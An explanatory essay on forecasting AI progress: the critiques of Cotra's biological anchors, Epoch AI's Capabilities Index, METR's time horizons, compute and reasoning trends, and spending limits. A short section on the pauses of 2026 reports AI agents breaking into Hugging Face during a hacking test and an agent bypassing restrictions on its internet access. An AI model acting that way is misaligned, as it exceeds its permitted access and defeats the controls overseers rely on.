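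Alexander's ranking of the errors depends on the threefold estimate of algorithmic efficiency, and such estimates vary widely. If training compute grew fivefold a year and methods and data added only the 1.57-fold found in Patel and Han's experiments, Cotra was nearly right about efficiency and her larger error was about computing. Her forecast for the total would still have been too low, because effective compute would have grown almost eightfold a year.

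Other critics had noticed the weakness earlier. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the report's long analysis amounted to assuming that Moore's law would continue, and that its efficiency forecast rested on one paper about image classifiers. Alexander thinks Nostalgebraist was wrong about Moore's law but right that a complicated model can depend on one or two guesses. Marius Hobbhahn wrote in 2022 that the model was overconfident because it used single values for the price trend and for efficiency instead of ranges. A range of 30% to 200% for efficiency would have produced a wide range of dates, and Cotra might have given an early arrival more than a 10% chance.

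### Does the brain's computing matter?

Yudkowsky rejected the method because, he argued, brains and computer programs use computing in different ways, so we can't infer how many operations one needs from the number the other uses. He also expected researchers to find a new approach that no estimate of steady algorithmic progress would capture. Alexander compared this to aeroplanes, which nobody could have built in 1900 with any amount of money but engineers could build by 1920.

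One answer is that an error in the anchor may shift the forecast only slightly if the trend is right. When effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, an anchor ten times too low makes the forecast only about one year too early. Alexander adds that the extreme anchors cancel out, so keeping only the most plausible one, a human brain with a horizon of hours to days, hardly changes the result.

This defence works only when growth is fast. At the 3.6-fold annual growth Cotra expected, a tenfold error shifts the date by almost two years. The shift is 3.3 years if computing power per dollar doubles every year, as Moravec saw in the 1990s, and ten years if it grows tenfold per decade, as McCluskey assumed. McCluskey's range for the brain's computing power spanned a factor of a million, which alone could have moved his date by sixty years at a fixed budget.

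Some of the anchors can now be checked against evidence. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks they can complete by how long a skilled person would take. By early 2026 the best systems could do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours, but were still not AGI. Alexander concludes that the horizon of seconds was too short. He thinks a horizon of years is unlikely to be necessary, since people can split most long projects into shorter tasks.

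Critics of his review replied that the method could not be defended by saying that its extreme estimates cancel out. If one person guesses that a town has ten residents and another guesses ten million, the middle guess on a logarithmic scale is 10,000. That may be right, but neither guess is evidence for it. Combining rough estimates works when each is slightly off. Multiplying five estimates that are each off by a factor of two typically gives a result off by less than a factor of five, because some of the errors offset each other. This fails if one of the estimates is unrelated to the answer, and the critics thought that counting operations in nematodes showed that Cotra's method could produce such estimates.

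They also disagreed about whether Yudkowsky's new approach had arrived. Since 2024, developers have improved results by letting models reason at length before they answer. The critics saw this as the kind of change Yudkowsky had predicted, because it let GPT-5 improve on GPT-4 with less than ten times the training compute, when earlier generations had needed about a hundred times more. Alexander had considered the change and judged it too small to overturn a forecast that covers twelve powers of ten. Another reply was that longer reasoning gives a quick, one-time gain and then becomes expensive, so larger training runs still matter most. The evidence supports Alexander on the narrower point, since the scaling laws have mostly held, but a forecast based only on training compute would have missed the gain from longer reasoning.

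Biological estimates of the time left until AGI have varied more than Yudkowsky predicted. In Alexander's paraphrase, he said that even two years before the end of the world, somebody would publish such an estimate showing AGI to be thirty years away. Moravec's estimates put it about ten years away in 1976 and forty in 1988, McCluskey's about twenty in 2017, and Cotra's 32 in 2020. Crox's 2025 recalculation used much the same method with newer inputs and put it only five years away.

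No event has yet proved Cotra's median wrong. Alexander calls it twenty years too late, but only by comparison with other forecasts, since informed opinion now favours dates from the late 2020s to the 2040s and Cotra herself had moved to 2040 by 2022. Yudkowsky gave few dates, though he once offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, not entirely seriously.

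## What do the past trends say about the pace of AI progress now?

AI capability has grown faster since 2024 than before on both main measures, Epoch AI's Capabilities Index and METR's time horizons. The index's growth had not slowed by September 2026, while the longest time horizons have become too uncertain to show a trend. Training compute grew at about the same rate throughout, so it can't explain the speedup by itself.

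### The Capabilities Index

Because few tests of AI stay useful for long, Epoch AI combines 41 of them into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method comes from school exams, where pupils who sat different papers still have to be compared. Each model gets an ability and each test a difficulty, and a computer looks for the values that best reproduce all the known scores. Epoch AI uses this formula in a related index of mathematics questions:

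chance of a right answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

The number a describes how sharply a question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and a model whose ability is three units higher has a 95% chance.

Suppose model A scores 90% on an easy test and 10% on a hard one, while model B takes only the hard test and scores 50%. A's two scores show how much the tests differ in difficulty, so the method can place B well above A without a score for B on the easy test.

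The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 points and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. Epoch AI warns that a score means nothing by itself, but a gain of 10 points should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

Epoch AI fitted two joined straight lines to the best scores from December 2021 to December 2025. The lines rise by 8.3 points a year (90% interval 6 to 11) until April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year (13 to 18) afterwards. The date of the change is less certain and could be anywhere from March 2023 to August 2024.

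In a newer analysis, with data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI separates reasoning models from the rest. These models write out a long chain of working before they answer, and OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024. Epoch AI finds that the best scores of reasoning models have risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models. The two groups' trend lines are also nearly five points apart in September 2024, so reasoning models brought a jump as well as faster growth.

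*I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that METR's faster trend began around February or March 2024, months before the first reasoning model, and that several non-reasoning models lie on it. The early start may partly come from the statistics, because two lines that have to join can't show a sudden jump, so the fit must start climbing early to reach the higher scores that follow. This doesn't explain why non-reasoning models lie on the faster trend.

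One later model provides a small test of the reasoning line. Epoch AI fitted the line to models released up to June 2026, and it predicts 165.3 points for 3 September, with a 90% interval of 162.0 to 170.8. Epoch AI put GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing that day, at 167.

Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were at the top of the index by mid-November, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. An undated Globaia dashboard shows a top score of 174, but it also shows GPT-4 at 122, compared with 126 in Epoch AI's September data. Epoch AI changed the index's statistical method on 4 November, which may explain the difference, so the 174 can't safely be compared with the older line.

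### METR's time horizons

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, where length is the time a skilled person needs. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks and records how long they take. It runs the model several times on each task, fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the task, which the model usually finishes several times faster than a person.

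METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks. It found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 and 196 days over the whole series. A correction in March lowered the recent readings by up to 20%.

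A model's measured horizon also depends on the choice of tasks. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks and 3 hours 34 minutes on the January set. A difference of that size matters little in a series that runs from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, but it could easily change the ranking of two models released in the same month.

When METR added Mythos to its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, in May 2026, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To accurately estimate the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails, and the original set had no tasks longer than 16 hours.

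A hypothetical example shows how large the error can be. Suppose a model completes 80% of four-hour tasks and 65% of 16-hour tasks. The type of curve METR uses, fitted to those two points, crosses 50% at about 49 hours. If the model had completed 70% of the 16-hour tasks instead, the curve would cross 50% at about 141 hours. With only a few tasks of that length, a difference of five percentage points could easily be due to chance.

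### What the measures leave out

Both measures rely heavily on work that a computer can mark. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found a speed-up in three of the four series it examined: the ECI, METR's horizons and an index of mathematics tests. The fourth, a set of programming problems called WeirdML, showed steady growth. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers may not have trained their models for those conditions. But it also has only one year of data from before reasoning models.

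In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR extended the method to other kinds of task, including self-driving and operating a computer. It found similar exponential growth, but the horizons differed widely across these tasks.

METR's tasks are also cleaner than most jobs. Each is self-contained, with clear instructions and a definite test of success, so a new employee could do it about as well as someone who knows the project. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when an automatic check scored it. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models some of its own real work. None of them, including the two at the top of its index, met the standard it expects of an employee. The trends are good evidence of faster progress in programming and mathematics, but weaker evidence about work in general.

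### Does training compute explain the speed-up?

The training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with no visible change of pace in 2024. If each tenfold increase in compute had still added as many points to the index as before, compute would have had to grow about 20-fold a year to speed up the index's rise from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year.

Single models show the same thing. The scores in this table come from Epoch AI's September 2026 data, and its estimates of training compute are rough:

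| Model | Date | Training compute | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 126 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 138 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 147 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 141 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 1 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 150 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 146 |

GPT-4.5 used ten times as much training compute as GPT-4 and scored about 11 points higher. GPT-5 gained another 12 points with roughly half the compute of GPT-4.5. Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored within a point of Grok 4 with less than a hundredth of the compute. Distillation from larger models may make the smaller models look better than they are, but ranking models by training compute would have put GPT-4.5 far above several that beat it.

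### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Much of the difference comes from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. The model tries a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful lines of reasoning more likely. This method works best in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, and these are also the fields where progress has most clearly sped up.

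Epoch AI's estimates suggest why GPT-5 could be trained with less compute. Epoch estimates that reinforcement learning for OpenAI's o3 used about 10% as much compute as pretraining. It assumes a share between 10% and 100% for Grok 4, and a tenth of that, or between 1% and 10%, for Grok 3. If a stage makes up 1% of total compute, making it ten times as large raises the total by only 9%, whereas enlarging pretraining tenfold would raise the total almost tenfold. OpenAI probably got more improvement for its money by adding reinforcement learning to a smaller model than it would have by building a successor on the scale of GPT-4.5.

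Reasoning also moves computing from training to use. A model with 100 billion weights needs about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP for each token it produces. A direct answer of 500 tokens therefore takes 10¹⁴ FLOP, while an answer with 50,000 tokens of reasoning takes 10¹⁶, a hundred times as much. The model's training compute does not include any of this computing.

Developers now run models on a single task for much longer than a long answer takes. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Anthropic had Fable 5.2 write a prototype operating system by coordinating over 1,000 copies for eight days. If 1,000 copies ran the whole time, their work would total about 22 machine-years.

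It was reasonable to compare past and present networks by training compute alone when running a network took little computing and a fixed number of operations. LeNet-5, for example, did the same number of operations for every digit. A reasoning model's score also depends on how much computing it is allowed per answer, so a comparison now needs both numbers, but companies seldom publish the second.

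### The case for continued fast progress

Samuel Albanie's *Reflections on 2025* revives Moravec's claim that AI progress keeps pace with researchers' access to faster hardware. Albanie, a former assistant professor who now evaluates AI systems, calls this the "Compute Theory of Everything". He came to believe it in early 2021, after a simple system with far more pretraining compute outperformed the computer vision methods he had spent months designing. He argues that the hardware due in the next few years makes the clusters of 2025 look like pocket calculators. If Moravec was right, AI progress will therefore not plateau soon.

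The supply of hardware supports his view so far. Epoch AI estimates that in the third quarter of 2026 the chip company Broadcom shipped processors with the computing power of 2 million H100s, twice as much as in the previous quarter. Training Grok 4 would have occupied roughly 145,000 H100s for 100 days, so Broadcom's shipments that quarter were enough for about 14 such clusters.

Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 458*, makes a similar argument based on spending. Performance has grown fairly predictably with computing power and data, and companies are putting hundreds of billions of dollars into data centres, so he considers some future progress already "locked in". He expects AI systems to be able to design their own successors by December 2028. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he sees the work up close and has a financial interest in its success.

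Albanie's argument is stronger about the supply of computing than about its effects. Moravec's rule failed for share prices, where far more computing brought little improvement, and it does not specify how much capability each increase in computing adds. Under the scaling laws, computing must also grow by the same proportion each year to keep up the pace of progress.

### The case for slowing

The philosopher Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his essays on AI and computing. One reason to expect this is that a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds relatively little to total computing only while reinforcement learning is small compared with pretraining. Raising it from 1% to 10% of pretraining computing adds 9% to the total, and raising it from 10% to 100% adds about 80%, but the next tenfold increase makes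 the total 5.5 times as large. Matheus Popst, commenting on the Alignment Forum, suggests on similar grounds that the speed-up may be temporary, because laboratories have been expanding methods that are expensive to scale but started from a very low level.

Money is another limit. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic was spending at an annual rate of almost $40 billion by the third quarter of 2026. Tom's Hardware estimated that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned to invest $725 billion in 2026. At fourfold growth, Anthropic alone would be spending more than that per year in a little over two years.

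The world's supply of chips is growing more slowly than the largest training runs. Epoch AI estimates from chip sales that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while training compute has been growing about fivefold a year. If the largest run used 1% of all capacity today, and runs did not get longer, the largest run would use 100% in seven years at those rates.

Electricity sets a similar limit. Epoch AI estimates that the largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, had a capacity of about 946 megawatts in September 2026. A centre with a hundred times the computing power, using the same kind of chips, would need about 95 gigawatts, the output of 95 large nuclear reactors. Chips that did ten times as much work per unit of energy would reduce this to 9.5 gigawatts. Spreading the chips over many sites would ease the load on local grids but wouldn't reduce the total power needed.

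Long reasoning also increases the load on a chip's memory. The chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory repeatedly as it produces tokens, and it must store intermediate values for all the text so far. Epoch AI therefore now rates chips used to run AI systems by memory and the links between chips, as well as by FLOP/s.

That rating is one of the optimists' better replies. It shows the capacity for running AI agents growing 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing. Running models may also be getting cheaper. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra beat its predecessor by 5.2 points on one test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

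Past trends also give optimists some support. Thompson and colleagues warned in 2020 that such growth in computing power was becoming unaffordable, but companies paid for several more years of it. More recently, the best score on the index rose from 150 in August 2025 to 162 in June 2026, or about 15 points a year. If the speed-up had come only from the cheap phase of reinforcement learning, progress should have slowed after Grok 4, when that phase was ending.

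This reply is convincing against predictions of a slowdown by mid-2026. It is less convincing about 2028 and later, because the index kept rising while spending tripled or quadrupled every year, and the dispute is about what happens when spending can no longer grow that fast.

### Does AI research feed on itself?

Progress could continue without such growth in spending if AI systems made research much faster. Clark reports that Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code and that the total amount of code has increased sharply. In one experiment, a single person directed nine AI agents that did AI safety research.

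Whether this leads to lasting acceleration depends on two quantities: how much each improvement in AI speeds up research, and how much harder the next improvement is to find. Suppose efficiency now doubles in 12 months, and the next doubling takes 50% more research because the easiest ideas are gone. If the better AI raises research output by 20%, the next doubling takes

12 × 1.5 ÷ 1.2 = 15 months

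and progress slows in spite of the help. If it raises output by 80%, the next doubling takes 10 months, the one after that takes just over eight, and progress keeps accelerating for as long as both percentages hold.

The amount of code is a poor guide to the first quantity. Clark writes that people at Anthropic spend more of their time checking the systems' output, and that these people often slow the work down. New training methods also need large tests, which occupy the chips for as long as before even though an agent can write the test program in minutes.

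Popst argues that the index began rising faster at least 18 months before AI coding tools could have made much difference to researchers. If so, feedback didn't cause the 2024 speedup, and its effects should have begun to show only from late 2025. Since then the index has stayed close to a straight line. Epoch AI found that several accelerating curves fit the data up to April 2026 nearly as well, so weak feedback could be present without being visible. The line could also stay straight if feedback only offsets the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

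### The pauses of 2026

Several times in 2026, developers paused training even though they had the chips, money and methods to continue. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company then paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent bypassed restrictions on its internet access, and it later shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

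These pauses were short, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. At 14 points a year, a two-week pause delays about half a point of progress on the index, far less than the uncertainty in any single model's score. But a year's halt across the industry would delay as much progress as the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. Nobody can tell from a hardware trend whether the owners will decide, or be told, to leave the hardware switched off.

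### If spending stopped growing

Suppose companies went on paying as much for their largest training runs as they do now, but no more. Training compute would then grow only as fast as computing gets cheaper. Epoch AI's figures are fivefold growth a year for leading language models since 2020 and 49% a year for the performance per dollar of AI chips since 2023. The time to the next hundredfold increase is

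years = logarithm of 100 ÷ logarithm of yearly growth

If training compute grows fivefold a year, the next hundredfold increase will take 2.9 years. If spending were frozen, compute would grow 49% a year and the same increase would take 11.5 years, almost nine years longer. Compute would then double about every 21 months, almost exactly its pace before 2010.

Better methods and data would soften the effect. The table adds two of the estimates of how fast they improve efficiency, 1.57-fold a year from Patel and Han and threefold from Ho and colleagues, and gives the time to a hundredfold increase in effective compute:

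| Yearly gain from methods and data | Spending keeps growing | Spending frozen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 years | 11.5 years |
| 1.57-fold | 2.2 years | 5.4 years |
| 3-fold | 1.7 years | 3.1 years |

If the index rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, freezing spending would slow its growth from 14 points a year to between 6 and 8 in the lower two rows, which is roughly the rate before 2024. Growth could well be slower than that, because much of the gain from better methods seems to depend on larger training runs, and researchers would have less additional computing for their experiments. It could be faster for a few years if companies moved money from pretraining to whichever stage gave the best return, as OpenAI seems to have done with GPT-5.
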